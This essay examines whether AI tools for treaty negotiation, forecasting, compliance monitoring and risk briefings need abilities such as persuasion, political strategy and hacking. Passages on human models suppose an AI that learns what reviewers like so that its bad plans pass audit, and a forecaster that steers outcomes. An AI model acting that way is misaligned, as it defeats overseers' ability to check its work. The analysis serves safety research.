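# Whether AI that supports governance needs the abilities that make AI dangerous

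## The four tasks and the abilities that worry safety researchers

In governance-support tasks, an AI system helps people make and keep agreements about dangerous technology, especially AI itself. Four such tasks recur in the literature: supporting negotiations, forecasting how governments and companies will act, monitoring whether parties comply with an agreement, and explaining risks to decision-makers. Advocates see these tasks as a way to get help from very capable AI without giving it control.

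The objection to this plan is that the work requires abilities that could also make an AI system dangerous. A good negotiator understands what people want, a good forecaster understands strategy, and an inspector of computer systems knows how to break into them. Safety researchers test new models for these abilities because a system that had them in full could do enormous damage. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in domains that seem low-risk. If they are right, giving a powerful system a modest role does little to make it safer.

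### Task-directed AGI and the preference for modest aids

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives a fairly exact version of the idea of keeping such a system to limited jobs. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. A task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, and it can complete each one with a bounded amount of effort and resources. If it is told to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops. It differs from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own authority.

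Arbital gives several reasons why the limited system might be easier to make safe. The system can ask its users questions before and during a task. Its makers have to describe only one goal, such as curing cancer without harming patients, rather than all of human values. And because the tasks are limited, its makers can in principle limit its power to what the tasks need. Arbital claims only that this reduces the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

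The argument about power is the one that matters here, and it holds only to the extent that the tasks are small. Arbital's contributors wanted a system that could still perform a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to end the danger from AI. The usual example is disabling the world's AI chips. Such a system would have to be stronger than everyone who might resist it. In a 2022 essay on pivotal-act intentions, the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected that a company with such a plan also gives its rivals and governments good reason to distrust it and race against it. He would rather have institutions outside the company share the work. Many small aids to cooperation fit that preference, because they leave decisions with people, and when one fails, its users can usually notice and switch it off.

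The main statement of the modest programme is *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It sorts the promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers, help people see what is coming. Coordination tools include automated negotiation, treaty verification, and monitoring that reveals dangerous activity without exposing everything else. Tools in the third cluster address particular risks, for instance by automating AI safety research or screening for pandemic pathogens. Forethought thinks that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

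Forethought's argument is mostly about timing. AI is moving fast enough that speeding up a risk-reducing application by a few months could make it available before the risk it addresses. Forethought would gain those months by collecting training data and benchmarks, building scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), steering computing power towards the useful applications, and removing obstacles to their adoption. None of these measures removes abilities from the underlying model. Forethought expects general progress to supply the raw ability and wants the tools to be ready when that happens. The plan never assumed a harmless model, so it is less exposed to the objection than it first looks. But it does assume that useful applications can be made to arrive before the risks they address. If the same model gains the skill of brokering a deal and the skill of manipulating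 the parties in the same month, it is hard to give deal-brokering tools a head start.

### Four jobs

Forethought's categories are broad, and the abilities involved are easier to see in particular jobs. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) is somewhat more specific and describes tools that could be built soon. The four cases below are even more specific.

Suppose five states want a treaty to cap the size of AI training runs, but disagree about how high the cap should be, how many inspections to allow, how to penalize a breach and when to start. A negotiation aid would learn from each state, in confidence, how much it cares about each issue and what it would do if the talks collapsed. It would then search for a package *x* such that *uᵢ(x) ≥ rᵢ* for every state *i*, where *uᵢ(x)* is the value that the state puts on the package and *rᵢ* is the value of its fallback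 without a treaty. The search is arithmetic and requires no persuasion. Finding the numbers is harder, because delegations bluff and often do not know their own limits, so a good aid has to infer what people want from what they say and do. It also ends up holding every *rᵢ*, which another state could use to work out how far each of its counterparts will give way.

Strategic forecasting usually has a single customer. For example, a government considering tighter export controls on AI chips may want to know whether a rival would respond by limiting mineral exports within the year. It needs two conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely that response is if the government takes a particular action. To use invented figures, the probability might be 35% if it tightens the controls and 10% if it leaves them alone. The difference between the two is the useful part. To produce it, the system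 needs good knowledge of the rival's politics and record and some idea of how its leaders reason, but it doesn't need to speak to them.

Suppose the treaty is now in force and members must declare every training run above a certain size. An undeclared run leaves traces in electricity use, chip purchases and traffic between data centres. A monitoring system compares these traces with the declarations and reports any mismatch to a human inspector. Most of this is pattern-matching on data that members hand over or that satellites collect. But a member that means to cheat can split the run across several sites or doctor its logs, and catching it takes some knowledge of how a competent cheat would hide. Before anyone can rely on the logs, someone also has to probe the equipment that produces them for weaknesses, which takes hacking skills. Forethought adds another requirement, an AI inspector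 that sees a state's secrets and can be trusted not to leak them.

The last task is to explain a risk assessment to a legislature. For example, an agency may have written two hundred pages on a new model for a committee that has an hour. The system drafts a short summary, answers questions and corrects misunderstandings. It succeeds if the legislators come to believe what the assessment supports, including its uncertainties, rather than what a persuader would want them to believe. Explaining and persuading may still require many of the same skills, since both involve guessing what listeners already think and which comparisons will help them understand. Forethought's 2025 list doesn't include this task separately. The closest matches are its fact-checking tools and, in the 2026 sketches, automated briefings and a "rhetoric highlighting" tool that flags sentences as persuasive but misleading.

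### The lists of dangerous capabilities

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known early list, which names six cognitive "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom was describing a machine far above human level, so each superpower is an extreme form of a skill that people also have.

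Shevlane and colleagues wrote for developers who must test actual models, and their list is longer and more concrete. Its nine entries are cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation. The harm they had in mind was on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order.

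Two of the entries are close to governance work. Political strategy is the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence. The example is a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations, and the strategic forecaster would need the same skill. Persuasion covers skill at shaping people's beliefs, "even towards untrue beliefs", so it also includes shaping them towards true ones. A system whose briefings reliably left legislators with accurate views would therefore show some of the listed ability.

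| Task | Bostrom (2014) | Shevlane and colleagues | Current OpenAI and Google frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation support | Social manipulation, strategizing | Persuasion and manipulation, political strategy | Manipulation, with differences described below |
| Strategic forecasting | Strategizing | Political strategy, long-horizon planning | No category of its own |
| Monitoring of compliance | Hacking | Cyber-offence | Cyber |
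| Risk communication | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Manipulation, with differences described below |

The table matches kinds of ability, but it doesn't show how much of each a task needs or cover combinations of abilities. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, and they noted that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one. So being unable to hack does not by itself make a negotiation aid harmless.

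The right-hand column draws on developers' frameworks for tying safeguards to measured levels of ability. OpenAI and Google agree on cyber-offence but not on persuasion, which two OpenAI documents treat differently.

The first, beta version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not qualify and that many of the problems need society-wide remedies. Instead of setting a capability threshold, it relies on rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for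 political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. An October 2026 update to the rules for behaviour made human agency one of five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Critics noticed the omission at once. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that persuasion had lost even the lower status of a "research category", which OpenAI gives to risks that it does not yet track. He is right that persuasion has no category of its own, but the research category for long-range autonomy still covers part of it. That category includes AI systems that carry out an attack without human direction, along with any social engineering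 (tricking people into giving access) that the attack needs.

Manipulation does have a heading in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties under California law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code treats harmful manipulation, cyber-offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction as systemic risks, and the framework has a heading for each. The framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. OpenAI sets levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

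Google, by contrast, announced a "critical capability level" for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A company representative told Axios that Google had built new tests for this ability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation as one of three misuse risks. It also adds earlier warning levels, but only for weapons and for risks from automated AI research and misalignment, so manipulation still has a single, high threshold.

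Anthropic's approach is deliberately narrower. Its 2024 policy set capability thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers only the catastrophic risks the company ranks highest and leaves other regulatory duties to separate documents. Outside these three companies, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) still tests for persuasion and manipulation, and reports that recent reasoning models are significantly better at both than earlier generations.

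An ability's absence from these frameworks does not show that it is safe. OpenAI justifies leaving persuasion out by the kind of harm it causes and who ought to deal with it. A definition based on deaths and damage will tend to miss a swayed election, which may kill nobody. OpenAI's position may also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, although the reason was hacking, not persuasion.

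### What "requires" can mean

The inference from "this task uses persuasion" to "this task needs a dangerous AI" can fail in several ways, which three terms help to distinguish. A system's *capability* is what it can do, its *propensity* is what it tends to do with that ability, and its *affordances* are the tools, access, permissions and time that people give it. The negotiation aid may be able to mislead a delegation (capability) but never do so (propensity). It will have more opportunity to mislead if it has a private channel to each delegate and remembers every conversation (affordances).

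A bounded task, one with a stated goal, limited means and a stopping point, mainly limits the affordances. Its goal may also influence the propensity. It doesn't change the capability, so the objection is correct to that extent. But harm usually requires capability, propensity and affordances together, and one safeguard that OpenAI lists against a misaligned model is a design that denies it the output channels or permissions it would need to cause harm. Such restrictions suit some of the four tasks better than others. A forecaster can be limited to returning a single number, and a monitoring system can be allowed to read logs but not alter them. The system that briefs a legislature can't be restricted this way, because its job is to talk to legislators, and it could manipulate them by doing so.

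How much capability a task needs is a separate question, and it involves two thresholds. The *usefulness threshold* is the level of an ability at which a system becomes worth using for a given task. It depends on the alternative. For example, a forecaster that only matches a ministry's own analysts may be worth having if it answers in a minute. The *danger threshold* is the level at which a system could cause very large harm under the safeguards in place. It rises when safeguards improve and falls when someone steals the model and removes the safeguards. Google's critical levels are similar, but Google defines them for a model without mitigations.

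OpenAI has placed a model at such a level for cyber-offence. Its framework rates a model Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra, its next model, and in September *Path to Astra* placed the model there. By then the threshold had already affected OpenAI's work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant share of the research on Astra and on cyber capabilities had stopped until it could meet a tougher security standard. No developer has described approaching or reaching such a level for persuasion or forecasting, and neither OpenAI nor Google has set one for forecasting.

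The thresholds divide the claim that a governance task "requires" a dangerous capability into three separate claims. *U* is the usefulness threshold of the ability a task uses, and *D* is the danger threshold of the same ability.

The weakest claim is that the task needs the same *kind* of ability as some catastrophe would. The table above more or less establishes this, but it settles very little, because harmless and harmful work can need the same kind of ability. For example, a village mediator and a confidence trickster both read people well.

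A stronger claim is that the level *U* is at least as high as the level *D*, so a system good enough to be worth using is already good enough to be dangerous. If *U* is lower than *D*, a system can be useful before it becomes dangerous. Whether such a range exists in practice is disputed, and the answer could easily differ from task to task. A treaty might need only a mediator as good as a competent diplomat, while inspecting a determined cheat's computers might require skills near the top of the scale.

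The remaining claim, *bundling*, is that training one ability up to *U* may push a second ability past its own danger threshold, even where *U* is comfortably below *D* for the first. Developers build today's leading models by general training on enormous amounts of text and then adapt them, so they don't train a skill such as negotiation by itself. If so, a task can raise concern even when it uses none of the listed abilities. For example, a model used only to summarize a risk assessment might also be able to write malicious code. The claim would fail if developers could train the useful skill separately, or remove the dangerous one afterwards without damaging the others.

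Assessing any of the three claims also requires knowing who does the harm. The AI may act on its own, against the wishes of its makers and users, or it may follow the orders of a dangerous person. OpenAI plans to guard against a misaligned model through the model's lack of autonomy, its alignment and human oversight, and against malicious users through refusals, usage monitoring and restricted access. Google classifies manipulation only as a misuse risk.

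Plans for bounded tasks mostly address the first danger, and they can make the second worse, since a malicious user wants an obedient system. Arbital concedes that a task-directed AGI brings a continuing "moral hazard", because its users face temptation for as long as they use it, whereas with a sovereign the temptation comes mainly while they are building it. Forethought acknowledges that coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it, and that tools that make commitments binding could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats. The usual defences against misuse are also hard to apply, because the customer is often a government, and requests that would help it coerce others look much like requests that would help it make peace. A negotiation aid that follows its instructions exactly poses little of the first danger, but if one of the five states secretly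 controls it, that state has access to the other four's fallback positions.

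## The theoretical case: modelling people and turning forecasts into plans

Two arguments from AI safety theory support the objection that governance work needs dangerous abilities. The first is that a system that can model delegates well enough to help them agree may also model them well enough to deceive them. The second is that a system that can predict what would follow from each of a government's options needs little more to turn those predictions into a plan. Neither argument depends on how well current models perform, so they won't go out of date as models change, but they also don't establish at what level an ability becomes dangerous.

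### An AI that does not model minds

The argument about people is easiest to see in a design that tries to escape it. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* sets out an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI alignment. "Genie" is Bostrom's name for a task-directed AGI. A behaviorist genie is one whose makers have kept it from modelling minds, apart from a short list of approved and fairly crude models. The case for building one has three premises:

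1. Several of the most dangerous things an advanced AI could do, including manipulating its programmers, require a detailed model of human or AI minds.
2. The makers can keep the system from forming such a model.
3. Without the model, the system can still do work of great importance.

The claim that an AI limited in how it models people could still do important work rests on engineering, since a system can design a machine or a molecule without any idea of what its users are thinking. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI with an extraordinary grasp of material objects and technology, which he thought could still perform some kinds of pivotal act. But Arbital calls the limit on modelling people "a very severe restriction", partly because it rules out many obvious ways of teaching the system what people value.

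Keeping models of people out of the AI is the hard part, because its makers would need a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a person or something that people have partly shaped. Nearly everything in governance work is partly shaped by people. Under the treaty on training runs, for example, a monitoring system that compares a data centre's power readings with its declared work might need only crude models of people. But if it has to work out how a clever cheat would disguise a run, it must model the cheat. A forecaster that predicts a rival government's response must model a whole cabinet. Negotiation support depends even more on modelling people, because it has to infer what delegations want.

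### Why knowledge of people weakens an audit

Yudkowsky's design is based on the assumption that models of people are dangerous. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, explained why they might be. They worried mainly that people would find it harder to check the work of a system that models people.

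Their example is an AGI that designs a transit network for a new city and presents its plan with supporting metrics and arguments. Human reviewers find the plan convincing. If the system knows a great deal about trains and nothing about reviewers, the reviewers' approval is good evidence that the plan is sound, because the system had no way to aim for their approval. The evidence is weaker if the system has learned what reviewers like, because some of the plan's appeal may come from that knowledge rather than from the quality of the design.

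Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose half of a system's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan is then good 90% of the time. Now suppose another system produces just as many bad plans but has learned what reviewers like, so that they approve 80% of its bad plans and still approve 90% of its good ones. An approved plan is now good only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% for all the system's plans, even though the reviewers are just as careful as before.

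Leaving out models of people does not completely solve this. If engineers adjust a system every time reviewers reject its work, the process still drifts towards work that reviewers fail to reject. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was much weaker, because it acts once per round of debugging rather than continuously inside the system.

They also worried about ordinary programming errors. If a mistake reversed the sign of its objective, a puzzle-solver would just be bad at puzzles, but a system built around human preferences might work against them. A good psychological model would help a faulty system predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. An accurate record of what people value is also useful to anyone who wants to threaten them.

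Losing an independent audit harms some of the four governance tasks more than others. It harms forecasting least, because events show whether a forecast was right, however persuasive it was. If the system predicts that a rival will limit mineral exports within the year, anyone can check at the end of the year whether the rival did. In a negotiation, each delegation can compare a proposed package with its own fallback, but it has to take the aid's account of the other delegations on trust. Risk communication is harmed most, because the legislators who judge whether a briefing was clear and fair are the people it was meant to influence. If a misleading briefing persuaded them, they would rate it highly. An agency can reduce the problem by having experts compare the briefing with the underlying assessment, but the system may also have learned to please those experts.

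### Can a safe system know about people?

The simplest reply is that an AI ignorant of people would perform too poorly. A critical comment on the Arbital page calls it "shocking" to imagine developers accepting such a loss of performance for the sake of safety. Developers have not accepted it so far. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that a system trained in an artificial virtual world would be less likely to form models of people than one trained on human text and video, but developers of the leading language models have trained them on human text.

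Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that a system that knows nothing about people has trouble working out what its instructions mean. Even a request for a transit network contains information about the people who will ride on it. They also conceded that an excellent theorem-prover or a machine for atomically precise manufacturing would not obviously lead to a good future. Someone would still have to decide what to do with it, and much of that work is governance. The design is therefore unsuitable for the tasks considered here, such as mediation, which requires modelling people.

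Another reply is that supervision itself teaches a system about people. In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that what a system learns about people depends mostly on its task and only a little on how its makers train it. Garrabrant replied that overseers reveal how people judge and reason when they correct the steps of a system's reasoning as well as its answers. Shah agreed that this was an exception. Using numbers he said he had made up, he suggested that such feedback might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten but add only 1% to a sales or marketing system's. Negotiation is much more like sales than physics. If Shah's guess is roughly right, the makers of a negotiation aid have little reason to limit supervision, because the task has already taught the system most of what supervision would reveal.

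By then Garrabrant's main concern was that modelling people is hard to tell apart from manipulating them when viewed from outside, rather than that a system might slide from one into the other. An overseer who can see something of a system's internal workings might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but distinguishing honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones is much harder. Shah agreed that this kind of oversight is harder but was considerably more optimistic that it could work. Their main disagreement seems to be about what tools for inspecting AI systems can do, which theory alone can't settle.

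The comment on the Arbital page also contains a deeper objection. If a system is safe only until it starts to think about people, something is already badly wrong with it, and the fault will probably show up some other way. The objection has a good deal of merit, because ignorance limits what a system can do without changing what it is inclined to do. The ignorance may also be temporary. Shah noted that a very capable scientific system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about people, and might learn fast. But the objection doesn't rule out keeping a system ignorant of people as a safety margin. Engineers add safety margins because they expect to have made mistakes they haven't found, and those are the mistakes that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

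The argument about people shows that AI for negotiation support and risk communication can't be kept safe by keeping it ignorant of how people think, so it has to rely on other safeguards. To show that every useful mediator is also a dangerous manipulator, we would need to know how accurate a model of people each job requires, and none of these writers offers an estimate. Experiments that measure persuasion directly are a better guide.

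### From a forecast to a plan

The argument about forecasts is more exact. Write *q(o | a)* for a conditional forecast, the forecaster's probability for outcome *o* if a government takes action *a*, and let *v(o)* be the value that the government places on that outcome. Decision theory then gives the expected value of each action:

*V(a) = Σ q(o | a) × v(o)*, summed over all the outcomes *o*.

The plan is to take the action with the highest *V*. The forecaster supplies only *q*, but once someone writes down the values and a list of actions, computing each action's *V* takes only multiplication and addition.

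A government might have to choose which inspection rules to propose for the treaty on training runs. It could propose inspections anywhere, inspections at declared sites only, or self-reporting by members with no inspections. The table below shows the forecaster's probabilities, which are invented for this example. The last three columns score each option for governments that want different things.

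| Policy | All comply | Some cheat | Talks collapse | Score: wants any treaty | Score: fears cheating | Score: wants collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections anywhere | 40% | 10% | 50% | 44 | 35 | 50 |
| Declared sites only | 45% | 35% | 20% | 59 | 27.5 | 20 |
| Self-reporting | 15% | 75% | 10% | 45 | −22.5 | 10 |

A government that prefers any treaty to none gives full compliance 100 points, a treaty with some cheating 40, and a collapse zero. Its best proposal is inspections at declared sites, which score an expected 59 points (0.45 × 100 + 0.35 × 40). A government that thinks a treaty with cheating is worse than none gives that outcome −50 points, and its best proposal is inspections anywhere. A third government has joined the talks to wreck them and gives 100 points to collapse alone. It should also demand inspections anywhere, and it can do so while claiming to want a strict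 treaty. All three governments used the same forecasts, and their questions to the forecaster would not have revealed which one was the saboteur.

Real strategy takes more than one move. Five options at each of six steps give 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences, which software could score in under four and a half hours at one forecast a second. A good plan also responds to what the other side does. If the other side has two possible replies after each step, the number of complete plans, each specifying what to do in every situation, rises to 5⁶³, or about 1 followed by 44 zeros. Software can still find the best plan by working backwards from the last step, which means examining only the million ways the moves and replies could unfold. A computer can feasibly make a million forecasts, which is far more than a ministry's analysts could.

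However, every forecast contains some error, so a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one whose score is too high. If all 15,625 sequences were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the winner's score would on average be inflated by nearly four standard deviations. A long search using mediocre forecasts can therefore produce a plan that is much worse than its score suggests. More accurate forecasts reduce this problem, so progress in forecasting also makes longer searches worthwhile.

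The forecaster on its own lacks the values, the list of options and the power to act that a planner needs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, describing agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. It argues that an AI needs all three before it can cause the loss-of-control disasters that the paper warns about.

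How reassuring this is depends on who does the harm. An AI acting on its own would need to acquire aims and power, and a forecaster that only returns numbers has no obvious source of either. A government already has both, and its officials can draft the options, so a forecaster becomes part of a planner as soon as they start using it. The derivation is therefore more relevant to misuse than to rogue AI. It also suggests limiting the number of questions the forecaster will answer, as a modest safeguard. A limit would barely inconvenience an analyst comparing three policies, but it would stop a search that needs a million questions.

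### Causes, and forecasts that change the outcome

The formula works only if *q* describes what an action would cause, which ordinary records often don't show. Suppose 50 states intend to keep a treaty and 50 intend to cheat. Inspections don't change any state's behaviour, but 45 of the honest states accept them and only 5 of the cheats do. Among the states that accept inspections, 90% comply, compared with 10% of the rest. A forecaster that has learned this pattern can predict which states comply with 90% accuracy, but if a government acted on the pattern by forcing inspections on every state, compliance would stay at 50%.

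Statisticians mark the difference by writing *q(o | do(a))* for the probability of outcome *o* when someone intervenes to bring about action *a*. The same problem arises in the earlier example of export controls. If governments usually tighten controls when relations are already bad, the bad relations may explain part of the gap between a 35% and a 10% chance of retaliation. A forecaster can therefore predict events very well and still give poor advice about which action to take.

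A forecaster that predicts well but is no help in planning would not be useful for policy advice, because the causal knowledge that makes advice valuable also helps people make plans. A government may still need far less of this knowledge to set a tariff than a conqueror would need to win a war.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a respected system announces that the treaty has an 80% chance of collapse. Members start to prepare for life without it, and their preparations make the 80% correct. If the system had announced 20%, they would have stayed calm, and 20% would have been correct. If *f(p)* is the true chance of collapse after the system announces *p*, then an announcement is accurate when *f(p) = p*, and here that is true of at least two announcements. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer one over the other, and whoever or whatever chooses between them influences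 whether the treaty survives.

Bengio and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025, and added that an AI rewarded for accuracy over the long run might score better by making the world more predictable. One of their remedies is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody ever saw its forecast. That removes the incentive, but a treaty secretariat that plans to publish the forecast wants to know what will happen after it does. A newer version of their design, described below, treats publication as another action whose effects the system predicts. If several announcements would be accurate, separate software chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect. Making the choice visible is an improvement, but someone still has to write the rules, and the five negotiating states may well disagree about them.

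### What the world-model theorem proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any sufficiently competent agent must have learned a model of its environment, which might seem to close the gap between forecasters and agents. Here a world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and an agent is a policy that receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can have several steps, and its depth is the number of steps.

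Suppose that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance that any policy could achieve. Then anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can work out each true transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

If a transition has a probability of 30%, an agent that falls at most 10% short of the best possible policy on goals up to depth 101 reveals that probability to within about 7 percentage points. At depth 1,001, the error shrinks to about 2 points.

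The proof shows how to infer an agent's forecasts from its choices, without the agent having to state them. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 30% of the time. An experimenter gives the agent a choice between two goals: to push the door 100 times and have it open at most *k* times, or to push it 100 times and have it open more than *k* times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice switches as *k* passes roughly 30. The experimenter can then estimate the probability from the value of *k* at which the choice switches.

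Richens and colleagues also recovered models from agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The models became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumptions. A second theorem shows that no such model can be recovered from agents that care only about the next step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random, see only part of their surroundings, or can handle a smaller range of goals.

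All of these results show that a competent agent must have a world model, but not that a system with a world model must be an agent. The theorem does imply that a system with no world model can't be a competent agent over long horizons, so denying a system that knowledge would be one way to keep it harmless. As with the behaviorist genie, this approach won't work for a strategic forecaster, whose whole value lies in its model of the world.

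Going in the opposite direction, from a world model to a policy, requires planning and a goal. Richens and colleagues observe that an accurate world model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further experience. The treaty example used the same derivation, and the goal still has to be added from outside. The theorem also assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. International politics fits these assumptions poorly, since a treaty that collapses may never come back.

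AI developers are already trying to use prediction to improve agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how digital environments will respond to an AI agent's actions, and explores using it either as a separate simulator or as part of the agent itself. It lists reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and the handling of long documents among the skills that both good prediction and general agents require. This is some evidence that the abilities to predict and to act come together, but the environments are software, and a model that predicts what a computer will do next may be of little use for predicting what a foreign ministry will do.

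### Tools, services and a disinterested predictor

Several researchers have proposed ways to keep AI systems from having every part of a planner. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted agents with what he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. Such a tool may do all the computation a planner does, including applying values and searching for the best option. It lacks only the power to act, and its user can look at the alternatives and reject them all.

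The essayist Gwern Branwen answered in 2016 that tools would lose out to agents. He argued that agents would be faster and cheaper because a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step. He also expected agents to be more intelligent, because a system that learns to choose what to read, what to compute and which experiments to run will learn more than one that passively receives data. The market has largely developed as he predicted, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues complained that the leading companies were increasingly focused on generalist agents.

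His point about speed is weak for most governance work, though. Treaty talks last for months, so negotiators don't need answers in half a second. The point is stronger for monitoring, where a hidden training run might finish before a committee has met. His point about intelligence applies even to a forecaster, which will surely do better if it can choose its own searches. But a customer can let a system choose which newspaper archive to consult without letting it decide whether to impose sanctions.

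In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different arrangement. He argued that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task and limited resources, and that the collection could be general without containing a general agent. This fits governance support well. One service might draft options, another might forecast their effects, and officials could score the options. However, as the treaty example shows, drafting, forecasting and scoring together make a planner, even though each is fairly harmless alone, so safety depends heavily on who connects them and whether anyone is watching. Drexler's proposal is also less reassuring if every service runs on the same general-purpose language model, because the boundaries then limit only the actions open to the model, not its abilities.

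The most developed answer is Scientist AI, a design that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It has a world model that generates explanations of the available data, and an "inference machine" that uses those explanations to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It keeps no memory between questions, and its developers never reward it for the effects of its answers. It also distinguishes the fact that someone made a claim from whether the claim is true, which ordinary language models tend to confuse. If a minister said that the talks were going well, the system records that the minister said so, but has to infer whether the talks are in fact going well.

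Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie would lack knowledge of people. Scientist AI keeps that knowledge, including knowledge of how people scheme and deceive, but is meant to have no goals that the knowledge could serve. Keeping the knowledge is clearly better for governance work, since a forecaster or mediator needs it. But the approach works only if training can produce a powerful predictor with no goals of its own.

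Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a partial proof that it can. The paper comes from LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded to build such systems. Its argument is that a predictor bent on serious harm would have to underestimate danger across many questions in a coordinated way, and that very few of the predictors that training could produce would do this by accident. The result is a bound:

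probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups whose members score about equally well on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, as the proof does not provide real ones. The reasons for expecting *R* and *C* to be small are plausible but informal. *C* should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it would favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence.

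The project is far from a finished system. The step that sorts raw text into facts and claims has a list of requirements but no algorithm. The bound also leaves out honest mistakes and covers only harms that take many coordinated errors, or very large ones. In a crisis, one modestly mistaken forecast about whether a rival is bluffing might be enough to cause harm. The bound also doesn't cover interactions between several predictors, which would arise if five states each used their own forecaster.

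Its scope also excludes misuse and agents that someone builds around the predictor. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how easily someone could build such an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. They also warned that people could use the system to write propaganda or to work out how to suppress an opposition. *AI Safety* (2026) accepts that predictors will be used inside agentic systems and gives the example of software that proposes to install a patch. Before allowing the installation, a control layer compares the predicted consequences with fixed safety limits, and other, partly independent checks supplement the prediction.

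The main defence against misuse is a similar guardrail, in which the predictor estimates the harm an answer would do and withholds it if the risk is too high. Governance work would test this guardrail severely. Suppose one of the five states asks whether a rival would accept a particular training cap, which is an ordinary question for a negotiator. If the state halves the range of possible caps each time, ten such questions will locate the rival's limit to within about a thousandth of the range. A predictor with no memory would assess each question separately and find it harmless. To notice the pattern and stop it, someone would have to keep a record of the questions outside the predictor and have the authority to refuse a government further answers.

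## Statistics across models: whether useful and dangerous abilities rise together

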